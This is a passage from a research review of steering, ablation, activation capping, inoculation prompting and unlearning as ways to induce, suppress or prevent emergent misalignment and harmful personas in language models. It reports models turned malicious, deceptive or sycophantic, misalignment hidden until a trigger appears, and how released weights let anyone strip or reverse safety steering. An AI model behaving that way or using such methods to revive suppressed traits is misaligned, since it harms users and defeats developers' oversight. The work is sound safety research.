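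To choose a layer, Raj steered at each one with strengths of 1 and −1 and found where the two results differed most. Raj then tried nine strengths, from −2 to 2, at the nine layers centred on that one, and kept the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. The gain is the change in the probability the model gives the answer showing the behaviour. The chosen layers were between 11 and 16 in the three models with 32 layers, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28.

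With the layer fixed, Raj chose the strength that changed the behaviour most but lowered accuracy by no more than a set limit on three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and if no strength met it, Raj set the strength to zero. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions.

The four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations. The behavioural effect was almost the same on new questions, with an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 12.5 on the questions used for selection. Accuracy was less dependable.

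| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

Some of the failures at the 1-point limit probably happen because the benchmarks are small. Raj required the lower end of the confidence interval to stay within the limit. Suppose steering turns 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, out of 1,500. Accuracy doesn't change, but the lower end of the interval is still more than a point below zero, so the setting fails.

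### What the checks rule out

A dose-response curve plots the behaviour against steering strength. Sun and Zhang had their model play the Dictator Game, in which one player receives $100 and decides how much to give another. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a strength of 3. A rise across several strengths makes it unlikely that a single lucky setting produced the result.

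The curve can also show that a trait and its opposite aren't on the same scale. Steering the model away from altruism made it slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but below that it offered more money again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may lie along a different direction. Strong steering may also have disrupted the model's reasoning.

Stronger steering also causes more disruption, so an effect that grows with strength still needs to be compared with the effect of random directions of the same length. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. A random direction lowered the measured rate by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The chosen direction still had effects of 18 to 34 points relative to the random one at those strengths, but comparing it only with the unsteered model would have mixed the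 two effects.

Raj compared each frozen setting with 20 random directions and added two stricter controls. One randomly swaps the labels within the pairs, which keeps the text and the extraction method but removes the consistent contrast. The other scales a random push until it changes the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real push does. This control builds on *SteerCheck* (2026), which studies the evidence needed to attribute an effect to a labelled direction. All three controls had average gains near zero, so neither the size of the push nor general disruption explains the 12-point effect.

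Checking coherence guards against scoring broken text as a trait. At extreme steering strengths, Sun and Zhang's model used grandiose language, made choices that contradicted its stated reasons and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) considered only combinations of layer and strength that averaged at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, and chose the one with the highest trait score.

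Many of the 36 writing-style traits tested in two models could not be steered strongly while keeping the text coherent. Formal tone, bullet points and words in capitals were among the easiest to steer in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. Using capitals is a very superficial trait, so being easy to steer is weak evidence that a trait is a high-level concept.

A change in a steered model's decisions is more informative than a change in its wording, and the two don't always agree. When Sun and Zhang steered their model towards forgiveness, a judge rated it as more forgiving, but in a game with a partner who had betrayed it, it entrusted that partner with less money. It wrote warmly about rebuilding confidence while recommending small, cautious sums. Judged by the ratings alone, the steering would have seemed successful. The altruism vector did change decisions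 in the intended direction, as the model gave more money in the Dictator Game.

Steering can pass all of these checks on average and still fail on many individual prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that vectors of this kind move behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs. If steering raised a trait by 30 points on 60% of prompts and lowered it by 15 on the rest, the trait would still rise by 12 points on average.

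### Moving a misalignment direction into another model

OpenAI's researchers had already made GPT-4o malicious by steering it with the toxic persona feature. Drake and Eberstadt asked whether a misalignment direction would also work in a model that had not been through the same fine-tuning, or even the same chat training.

Researchers took directions from copies of the Qwen2.5-32B chat model that had become misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code, and added them to the base model. They also took a direction from a misaligned fine-tune of the base model and added it to a chat model fine-tuned on secure code. In each case, the two models shared only their pretraining.

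Steering with directions from three separately trained models produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time on average, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length. A fourth model had given too few misaligned answers to define a direction. In a separate test of 800 answers, steering with a sentiment direction produced misaligned answers only 0.4% of the time, so a contrast in emotional tone wasn't enough to reproduce the effect. Misalignment increased with steering strength until the answers became incoherent, and it appeared on all eight test questions.

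The effect is small, adding fewer than two bad answers per hundred. But LoRA training on insecure code had produced only 3.4% bad answers in the chat model, so there was no large effect to reproduce.

A more serious worry is that Drake and Eberstadt had estimated the direction from answers to the same eight questions. On 20 new questions, the base model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time when steered with the direction, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with no steering. The direction evidently represents something more general than habits of answering the original eight questions.

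### Removing a direction and adding one are different tests

Adding a direction shows how it can change a model's behavior. To test whether a misaligned model depends on its direction, Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction. They used the chat model they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, because the insecure-code models misbehaved too rarely to measure a reduction easily.

| Intervention while the model runs | Misaligned answers |
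|---|---|
| None | 21.4% |
| Ablate a random direction | about 22% |
| Ablate its own direction in the most effective band of layers | 9.8% |
| Ablate its own direction at every layer | 3.1%, with some loss of coherence |

Ablating the direction from the insecure-code models did not remove the behaviour. The bad-medical model therefore depended on its own direction for roughly half of its misalignment. The other half may have come from other directions, which would fit the earlier finding that full fine-tuning spread the trait over many components of the weights.

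Drake and Eberstadt repeated both tests with the direction they had built independently from evil and ethical instructions. Adding it caused misalignment in all three models (the base model, the original chat model and the secure-code fine-tune), and it beat random directions every time. Yet it overlapped only modestly with the directions from the misaligned models, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.55 that fell to between 0.07 and 0.17 after rescaling.

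In the original chat model, adding the independently built direction raised the share of misaligned answers to 11.5%. Adding a direction of the same length from a misaligned fine-tune produced no misaligned answers in 800 responses to the usual questions. Drake and Eberstadt suggest, but did not test, that this second direction includes components that correspond to misalignment only in the fine-tuned model.

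Ablation gave the opposite ranking. Removing the independently built direction from the bad-medical model left 27.3% of answers misaligned, while removing the model's own direction in the same run left 10.1%.

Steering along a direction can cause a behaviour even if the fine-tuned model's own version of that behaviour doesn't depend on that direction. Suppose misbehaviour depends on the sum of two coordinates, and fine-tuning moves the activation from (0, 0) to (3, 0). Adding (0, 3) to the original model's activation gives the same sum, so steering along the second coordinate also causes the misbehaviour. Ablating that coordinate in the fine-tuned model does nothing, because it is already zero.

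Several directions can bring out similar behaviour, so no single one can be identified with the bad persona, and a given fine-tune may rely on only some of them. A successful steering experiment is therefore limited evidence of where fine-tuning stored a trait, since a vector can produce the same behaviour through a mechanism that the training never used.

### Activation capping

Ordinary steering pushes every token by the same amount, including tokens that need no correction. In place of a constant push, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which sets a floor on how assistant-like the activations can be:

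$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the component of the activation $h$ along it, and $\tau$ is the floor. If the component is above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds the difference along $v$, which raises the component to $\tau$.

If $h$ = (3, 4), $v$ = (1, 0) and the floor is 5, the component of $h$ along $v$ is 3. This is 2 below the floor, so $h$ becomes (5, 4). An activation of (7, 4) is already above the floor and would not change, whereas constant steering by 2 would move it to (9, 4).

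Lu and colleagues had to apply the floor to several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values recorded while the models answered questions as the assistant or in other roles.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary of the work gives the reduction as roughly 50%. In one conversation without capping, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were awakening an AI's consciousness. When the researchers replayed the same messages with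 capping, Qwen answered with appropriate caution.

The unsteered models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful answers to roughly 26% to 35% of them. Lu and colleagues picked the settings by comparing results on this type of prompt and on these benchmarks, without a frozen test like Raj's, so the trade-off may be a little worse on new material.

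Anthropic describes capping as a light intervention that leaves most behaviour unchanged. That may be slightly overstated, because the floor is close to the average value for ordinary assistant answers. Many of these answers must therefore fall a little below the floor, although they would need only a small correction.

Capping also would not necessarily correct a trait that fine-tuning had added to the default persona. It keeps a model near its assistant persona, and a flattering or reckless assistant might already be above the floor. Lu and colleagues tested characters evoked by prompts and conversations, so their results don't show whether capping would correct such a trait.

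### Correcting a fine-tuned model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested a fine-tuned trait using methods closely related to capping. They trained a classifier to separate activations in honest and dishonest answers, then corrected activations only for tokens on the dishonest side of its boundary. One method moves the activation to a fixed target on the honest side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so a component of 3 becomes 7 if the boundary is at 5.

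The constant push and the two selective methods made Llama 3.3 70B similarly honest when a malicious system prompt told it to deceive. The constant push reduced performance on all three benchmarks and made long conversations more repetitive. Reflection preserved performance best.

They then took a copy of Llama that had become misaligned after training on risky financial data. It scored 46.2% on a test of honesty, compared with 56.3% for the original model. The selective methods raised the copy's score to 79.4% and 74.6%, using a direction extracted from the original model.

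Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the honesty direction largely intact, so developers could extract a direction from a model they trust and use it on later versions. The scores support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that steering reversed the effects of fine-tuning, because the steered model was far more honest than the original model had been without steering. Steering the original model in the same way produced similar scores, 81.2% and 75.5%. The intervention appears to set the level of honesty largely regardless of where the model starts, so any change that fine-tuning made may still be present.

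### Where a setting stops working

A threshold works only if ordinary text falls on the side the method leaves alone. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, moving tokens to a fixed target made Llama somewhat less capable because many neutral tokens fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method kept correcting text that wasn't dishonest.

Other languages raise the same problem for capping. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted Qwen 3 32B's Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.89 to each other, so noise accounts for little of the difference between Swahili and English.

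Yoo and colleagues then compared the model's default state in each language with the floor that Lu and colleagues had calibrated in English. The default state was above the floor in English and below it in all 30 other languages. A cap meant for unusual behaviour would therefore alter the average default answer in those 30 languages, most of all in those with little text on the web. They measured only these positions, so the effect on answer quality is unknown.

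Constant steering transferred across languages better than the geometry might suggest. In nine languages, steering strongly towards the assistant cut clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23%, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. Steering away from the assistant with a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful answers than steering with the English one.

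Steering one trait can also change another. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) built separate directions for three parts of an empathetic reply: acknowledging someone's feelings, interpreting their situation and asking them to say more. Each direction strengthened its own part in all three models tested. But steering towards questions also reduced emotional acknowledgement, by 0.23 on a two-point scale in Llama 3.1 8B.

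Ha and colleagues next prompted the models with personas such as "cynical person" and "engineer" and measured how far the activations shifted. The three empathy directions together accounted for only 2.6% to 3.1% of the shift's squared length. (For example, a shift of (1, 6) has a squared length of 1² + 6² = 37, and the first coordinate accounts for 1/37 of that, or 2.7%.) Turning these directions up or down would therefore leave most of a persona prompt's effect on the activations unchanged.

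The directions may explain more than 3% of the change in empathy, because an engineer persona also changes vocabulary and subject matter. Those changes add to the total shift without necessarily making the reply more or less empathetic. The measurements also differed, since Ha and colleagues built the directions from the last token of existing replies but averaged the persona shifts over every token of new ones.

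Steering can also damage abilities that nobody tested when choosing the strength. Raj's settings with a 3-point limit reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 10 points on average, although the test had only 64 problems and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Multiple-choice results did not reliably predict the effects on free writing. Steering for sycophancy worked in both, but steering for hallucination in either direction slightly increased it in free writing.

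### Who can switch it off

Herbster and colleagues apply their corrections with hooks, small pieces of code that alter activations as the model produces each token. The hooks don't change the weights file. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the hooks on for every user, and users who only send the model text can't remove them.

Developers who release a model's weights can't ensure that steering stays on. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the hooks, and the trait they suppressed returns at once. They could also strengthen the trait by reversing the sign of the steering vector, without further training. This kind of steering therefore only suppresses a trait, however well it works while it is on.

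## Keeping a trait from forming during training

Steering a finished model shows which activations can produce or sustain a trait, but the trait may have formed with the help of something the model no longer depends on. To test for this, researchers can block a direction in the activations, or push along it, throughout fine-tuning, then switch the intervention off and test the model. If the model has learned its training data but lacks the trait, the trait probably needed that direction to form. If the trait appears anyway, training produced it in another way.

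Tests of a safeguard should check that the model still learns from its training data, because a model that learned nothing wouldn't become misaligned either. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026) uses four criteria to evaluate safeguards for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A safeguard should prevent broad misalignment, still let the model learn the narrow behaviour in the data, let it learn harmless tasks well, and keep it coherent.

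### Finding the persona before fine-tuning

A direction taken from a misaligned model may only reflect what training has already done. Nadaf's reckless-speaker directions avoid this problem because they come from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad fine-tuning.

In the experiment described earlier, Nadaf had the model answer 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral prompt. The model then read each answer twice, once after a description of the writer as reckless and once after a description of the writer as careful. For each answer, Nadaf subtracted one reading's average activations from the other's at each of 24 layers, which gave 288 difference vectors per domain.

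Nadaf then found the four perpendicular directions that best captured each domain's differences. Four directions span a four-dimensional subspace, much as two directions span a plane. If $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$ are the angles between two of these subspaces, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.51 across the six pairs of domains, with a range of 0.48 to 0.55. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of this model's residual stream would overlap by about 0.0008. The code subspace overlapped with the others nearly as much as they overlapped with each other, which matters because training on insecure code produced the original case of emergent misalignment.

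Overlap across domains isn't enough to identify a persona. Style contrasts, such as formal against casual, overlapped by 0.80 across the same domains, probably because formality looks similar in medicine and in code. The small overlap between the style and persona directions is better evidence of a distinct persona. Nadaf examined only the chat model, so the subspace could have come from pretraining or post-training.

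### Removing it throughout training

For the training experiments, Nadaf used a version of the subspace with up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, saved before any fine-tuning began. If the columns of $Q$ are the directions at one layer, the intervention is

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

This is ablation with several directions instead of one. If $Q$ covered the first two of three coordinates, an activation of (3, 4, 5) would become (0, 0, 5). The same operation removes these directions from the gradients that pass back through the layer, so no training signal passes through them there.

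Nadaf fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice, both with and without a projection that removed the subspace, and switched the projection off before testing. Over three training runs, 27.7% of answers were misaligned after ordinary training, compared with none of 2,100 after training with the subspace removed. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Two variations gave much the same result.

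| Training | Misaligned after ordinary training | Misaligned after training without the subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, one pass through the data | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Financial advice, two passes | 25.3% | 0.02% |
| Extreme sports advice, one pass | 25.9% | 0.0% |

The second pass is informative because misalignment returned during a second pass with BLOCK-EM, whose training penalty discouraged misalignment but did not make it impossible. A model can incur a small penalty or avoid it by using other directions, whereas projection sets the removed component to exactly zero.

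The subspace also overlaps with the default assistant's direction, so removing it might simply have disrupted the assistant persona. Nadaf therefore repeated the training, removing only the part of the subspace that does not overlap with that direction, and misalignment was still 0.0%.

The random control is less demanding than it looks because the model uses the persona subspace much more than a random one, so removing the persona subspace takes away more of the activation. A fairer control, which Nadaf did not run, would remove an equally active subspace unrelated to personas.

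The projection was much less effective when Nadaf applied it only after training, while a misaligned model was answering. The rate then fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, the 36% reduction described earlier. A trait may need the subspace to form but later affect answers partly without it. Alternatively, the projection may be weaker on a finished model.

It also mattered whether the projection acted on activations or on weights. Removing the same directions from the weight gradient left misalignment at about 27%. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace, misalignment was 11.5%, so training within the subspace alone could still install some of the trait. The gradient runs trained two kinds of weight matrix instead of seven, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with the activation runs.

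### Adding it to a model that was never fine-tuned

If the subspace matters for misalignment, adding it to the original model should produce some misalignment. To test this, Nadaf steered the original model along the subspace's leading direction at each of the three layers, expressing the steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation.

| Steering strength | Misaligned answers |
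|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% |

At a steering strength of 0.30, 98% of answers were still coherent, and the steered model gave misaligned answers more often than the fine-tuned model did. At 0.50, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent. A random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths.

Steering the original model can produce a behaviour through a mechanism that fine-tuning never uses, as Drake and Eberstadt's ablations showed. Nadaf's evidence is stronger than steering alone because the directions were fixed in advance and removing them during training had the opposite effect. The two interventions don't match exactly, though, since Nadaf added one direction per layer but removed up to four.

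### The narrow behaviour disappeared too

Before the experiment, Nadaf required that the model still learn to give reckless financial advice, at a rate within five percentage points of the ordinary fine-tune's. The model trained without the subspace failed this requirement, giving such advice in none of its scored answers, compared with 90.2% for the ordinary fine-tune.

This is the main weakness of the result. Any of three explanations would give 0% on both measures. Giving reckless financial advice may be one case of acting as a reckless adviser, so that no intervention could remove the general character and leave the narrow behaviour. Or the projection may have prevented the model from learning to portray any bad character, or from learning much from this dataset at all.

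Nadaf acknowledges that the control with harmless training data is not independent evidence. That model kept its task completely under the same projection, but Nadaf scored the narrow task with the same alignment rating used to detect misalignment. Anything that makes answers more aligned will push the task score towards 0% for a model trained on bad advice and towards 100% for one trained on good advice.

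A related experiment suggests that keeping a trait from forming can damage a model's ability to portray it on request, which a novelist or a fraud investigator might legitimately need. Nadaf identified eight directions that previous fine-tunes on bad advice had tended to write into, and stopped a new fine-tune from writing there. This modestly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers. But when a prompt asked the model to play a competent bad adviser, its preference for in-character answers also fell sharply, from 9.31 to 3.50 on a log-probability scale. Blocking random directions instead left that preference at 9.56.

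### Concept-ablation fine-tuning

The narrow behaviour does not always disappear. Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also projects directions out of the activations during training, but the model runs normally afterwards. It finds the directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

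Drake and Eberstadt tried a simpler version on Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it with LoRA on insecure code and ablated a single "persona" direction, the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Over three runs, misalignment averaged 5.1% with no ablation, 5.0% with a random direction ablated and 1.2% with the persona direction ablated. In the one run for which they report it, insecure code made up 8.0% of the model's code after persona ablation and 10.4% after random ablation, so the model seems to have kept most of the narrow skill of writing insecure code.

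Ablation spared the narrow behaviour in code but abolished it in financial advice. This may be because a model can write insecure code without having a bad character, as careless programmers often do, while it is harder to imagine a model giving consistently reckless advice without being a reckless adviser. However, the projections also differed, as Nadaf removed several directions at each layer and Drake and Eberstadt removed one.

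Concept ablation also has a practical drawback. Nadaf points out that its directions come from comparing a model with a misaligned fine-tuned version, so developers must first train the kind of model they are trying to prevent.

### Steering away can strengthen a trait

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting a persona direction during training strengthened it instead of removing it. They fully fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on bad medical advice while steering three middle layers away from the misalignment direction, then tested the models with the steering off. The figures are averages over three training runs.

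| Model | No steering | Steered away from the persona | Steered along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | Between 15.5% and 19.4% in each run |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Misalignment rose in all six runs. Random steering lowered it, so general disruption can't explain the rise. In the one run of the larger model that tested both strengths, misalignment was 33.5% with half-strength steering and 31.3% with full-strength steering, so the effect did not keep growing with strength.

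Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. In a made-up example, suppose the model needs a persona component of 3 to fit the bad advice, starts at 0, and can fit the data only through this component. During training, the component is the sum of what the weights supply and what the steering adds. After training, only the part from the weights remains.

| Intervention during training | Component the weights must supply | Component once the intervention stops |
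|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Steer away by 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Steer towards by 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate | No amount helps | 0 |

Steering away from the trait still lets the weights change the activation's component along the trait direction, so training can restore that component by increasing the weights' contribution to it. Ablation sets the component to zero regardless of the weights, so the gradient along it is also zero and training doesn't push the weights to increase it. A real model can also fit its data in other ways, so the table describes the pressure on the weights but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

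Drake and Eberstadt conclude that removing the direction works when the persona is a shortcut for a task such as insecure coding, but can backfire on openly bad advice. Their medical experiment supports only part of this, because it subtracted the direction rather than ablating it. Nadaf ablated persona directions during training on openly bad financial and sports advice, and misalignment vanished. The type of operation may therefore matter more than the type of data. But the two studies also differ in model size, the number of directions, and whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Running ablation and subtraction on the same medical fine-tune, with the same direction, would be a cleaner comparison.

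### Steering towards a trait to prevent it

The third row of the table shows the idea behind preventative steering, proposed by Chen and colleagues in 2025. To stop a model from becoming malicious, the developer adds the malice direction to its activations during training. The model can then fit malicious examples without changing its weights much in that direction, and most of the malice disappears when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt describe their result as the mirror image of this method. If training adds more of a trait when the model is steered away from it, training should add less when the model is steered towards it.

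Chen and colleagues also tried penalising movement along the trait direction. According to Nadaf, this failed because the model learned to express the trait through other directions. Preventative steering may avoid this problem by removing the need for the change instead of blocking it.

Drake and Eberstadt steered towards the persona too, during full fine-tuning of the 32B model on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 0.50% of the time with or without steering, and 0.58% of the time when steered along a random direction. This confirms that steering a model towards a trait during training need not leave the trait in its weights. The experiment can't show whether steering prevents misalignment, because there was almost none to prevent. Steering also appeared to weaken the model's learned tendency to write insecure code. The insecure share of its code fell from 19.5% to 15.9%, compared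 with 13.7% for a model trained on secure code, although most of the drop came from one of the three runs.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted trait in a system prompt added to the training examples, fine-tunes the model as usual, and leaves the prompt out afterwards. This method doesn't require access to the model's activations, so it also works through a commercial fine-tuning service.

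Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tested the method on harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters, and the model showed both habits when answering unrelated questions. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English and often still used capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish half, the finished model reliably answered in French.

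Fine-tuning with a single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced broad emergent misalignment from each of three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still showed the narrow behaviour from each dataset without the prompt.

The toy example of the medical adviser suggests why this works, because a bad answer is weak evidence about the adviser's character when the prompt asked for it. Betley and colleagues' educational insecure code probably works the same way. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere.

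Their controls support this explanation. A prompt that described the hidden flaws in the code worked, but a closely matched prompt about writing code that didn't mention the flaws did not. In another experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against speaking Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, without mentioning the language. "You are Alice" worked less well against writing in capitals, and they could not explain why.

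Nadaf found a sign of the same effect at the start of training. When a prompt framed the bad behaviour as expected, the first training step pushed the model less strongly towards misaligned answers. A scrambled version of the prompt had about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not continue these runs to see whether the finished models behaved better.

Drake and Eberstadt did test finished models. They presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise that the user had requested. In three runs on the 32B chat model, misalignment fell from about 5% to zero. The narrow behaviour, writing insecure code, also fell, from roughly 27% of the model's code to 10%. Their prompt asked for insecure code, so the model may have learned to write it mainly when asked. Tan and colleagues' prompt about malice described the broad trait, which would explain why the narrow one survived in their experiment.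 A developer therefore has to decide which behaviour to name in the prompt.

The results also depend on the model and the wording of the prompt. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it learn to write in capital letters less well, but this did not happen with Qwen2.5-7B. Prompts that mentioned malice almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, while prompts that mentioned only evil were somewhat less effective.

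### When an inoculated trait returns

If inoculation makes a trait unsurprising under one prompt, the model may learn the trait as a response to that prompt. Tan and colleagues saw signs of this when they found that various system prompts could bring back broad misalignment, including a short one about the security of the model's code that did not tell it to be malicious.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies: inoculation, mixing harmless examples into the bad data, and fine-tuning the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers. With any of them, a model could look aligned in standard tests but still be as broadly misaligned as an untreated model when a trigger was present. The triggers were often cues from the bad training data, such as insecure code, and for inoculated models they were hard to list in advance.

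*Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, a forum post, gives an example of a training prompt that describes the model as often encouraging dangerous behaviour in its advice about extreme sports, but as helpful, honest and harmless on everything else. Using that prompt or a similar one after training can bring back misalignment well beyond sports, even though the prompt limits the bad behaviour to that subject. This suggests that training linked the prompt to more than a habit of giving bad sports advice.

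Similar wording only partly predicts which prompts will bring the trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to do so if its activations resembled those of the inoculation prompt. A developer could use this to search for risky prompts that share no obvious words with the original. The finding also fits the high-level hypothesis better than the idea that the trait is tied to particular words, although similar activations could reflect a shared subject or format as well as a shared persona.

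The return of these traits complicates the evidence that inoculation works at all. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which covers seven experimental set-ups, warns that removing the training prompt also changes the conditions under which the model is tested. A model may tie what it learned to any regular feature of its training prompts, so a trait could fade when that feature disappears, whatever the prompt said. Tan and colleagues' matched prompt about writing code partly answers this objection, because they also removed that prompt before testing and the misalignment remained. A descriptive prompt may still be a better trigger than a bland one, and the default persona may change less because the model ties the trait to the prompt instead.

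The persona-preserving penalty left the same kind of gap, since that model misbehaved mainly when it saw its session number. It is unknown whether Nadaf's projection leaves one. Nadaf did not ask the model trained without the persona subspace to play a reckless adviser, which would help to find out and would also show whether the model could still portray a bad character.

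## Removing a trait from the weights

Safeguards during training cannot help once a finished model has an unwanted trait. A developer who still has the original weights can remove the trait by going back to them, but this also removes everything else the model learned from fine-tuning. Removing only the trait is harder.

A trait that no longer shows in a model's behaviour may be suppressed rather than removed. To tell the difference, researchers have to try to bring the trait back.

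| Test | What the trait's return would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ask for the trait in new words | The edit covered only certain phrases |
| Ask repeatedly, or over a long conversation | The edit made the trait less likely but left it available |
| Ask in another language | The edit depended on English wording |
| Add the trait's direction to the activations | Later layers still turn that direction into the behaviour |
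| Retrain briefly on a few examples | Most of what the trait needs is still in the weights |

The injection and retraining tests need a comparison with the original model, because both methods can misalign an ordinary chat model, as Nadaf's steering and the many fine-tunes on bad advice showed. If the trait returns no more easily in the edited model than it appears in the original, the edit has probably undone what fine-tuning added. If it returns less easily, the edit may also have removed something the original had, such as the ability to write a convincing villain. Every test also needs a check on the quality of the answers, since a model that produces only gibberish would not show the trait either.

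### Deleting answers leaves the persona

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model forget something without retraining it from scratch. Most methods target facts or passages of text. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tested whether such methods also work on personas. (This is not the Li who compared misalignment directions across datasets.)

The PersonaUnlearnBench benchmark covers six chat models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters and five personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. Each persona has a desirable counterpart. The sycophant's, for example, is supportive but willing to disagree. A model answers the same question under a system prompt for the persona and under one for its counterpart. In one question, the user plans to take out a 30-year variable-rate mortgage because a friend said fixed rates are for suckers.

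The unlearning methods train on 400 matched pairs of the model's own answers. The test uses 50 new questions, each with five new pairs of instructions, and reports four scores from 0 to 100:

- Target forgetting is high if the model doesn't show the persona when told to.
- Counterpart preservation is high if it can still show the counterpart.
- Response quality measures whether the answers are coherent, relevant and complete.
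- General utility is the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and instruction following.

To measure target forgetting, another model grades each answer from 0 (no sign of the persona) to 4 (dominated by it). If the average grade is $\bar L$, the score is $25(4 - \bar L)$, so an average grade of 1 gives 75.

Many unlearning methods make particular answers less likely, but a persona can produce endless others. If a model has 1,000 equally likely rude answers to a question and training removes 400 of them, it will give one of the other 600. Something like this happened when Li and colleagues applied negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers, to the impolite persona in Llama-3.1-8B. After 30 updates, the model had largely stopped reproducing its old rude answers and was writing new ones. A measure of how much of the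 original answers could be recovered had fallen from 0.219 to 0.042, while target forgetting had risen only from 5.3 to 8.5.

Another method, gradient ascent, raises the model's prediction error on the unwanted answers. In the same experiment, it scored 73.7 for forgetting but only 1.1 for response quality. The grader could make sense of 19 of the model's 250 answers.

NPO did better with longer training and tuned settings. It reached 49.0 on the impolite persona and 99.5 on the sycophantic one in the same model, but only 8.8 on the hallucinating one, below the original model's 13.1. A method that works on one persona may therefore fail on another.

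### How PACE edits a persona

Li and colleagues propose persona contrastive erasure (PACE), which changes the model's internal state before the model starts to answer. PACE finds a persona direction in the usual way, from the persona answers and their counterparts. It then trains the weights so that a prompt asking for the persona produces a different activation at the last prompt token, a position Loos and Eberle had found especially important for dispositions.

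Let $h_i^t$ be the activation at that token when the prompt asks for the persona on question $i$, and $h_i^c$ the original model's activation when the prompt asks for the counterpart. Let $\hat v$ be the persona direction, scaled to length one. Ordinary answers also have some component along $\hat v$, so PACE doesn't aim for zero. It asks the persona activation's component to be at least a margin $m$ below the counterpart's, and penalises only the excess:

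$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; \hat v \cdot h_i^t - \hat v \cdot h_i^c + m\big)$$

This loss says nothing about the other directions, so on its own it would let the activation drift somewhere that produces poor answers. A second loss removes the component along $\hat v$ from both activations and compares the directions of what is left:

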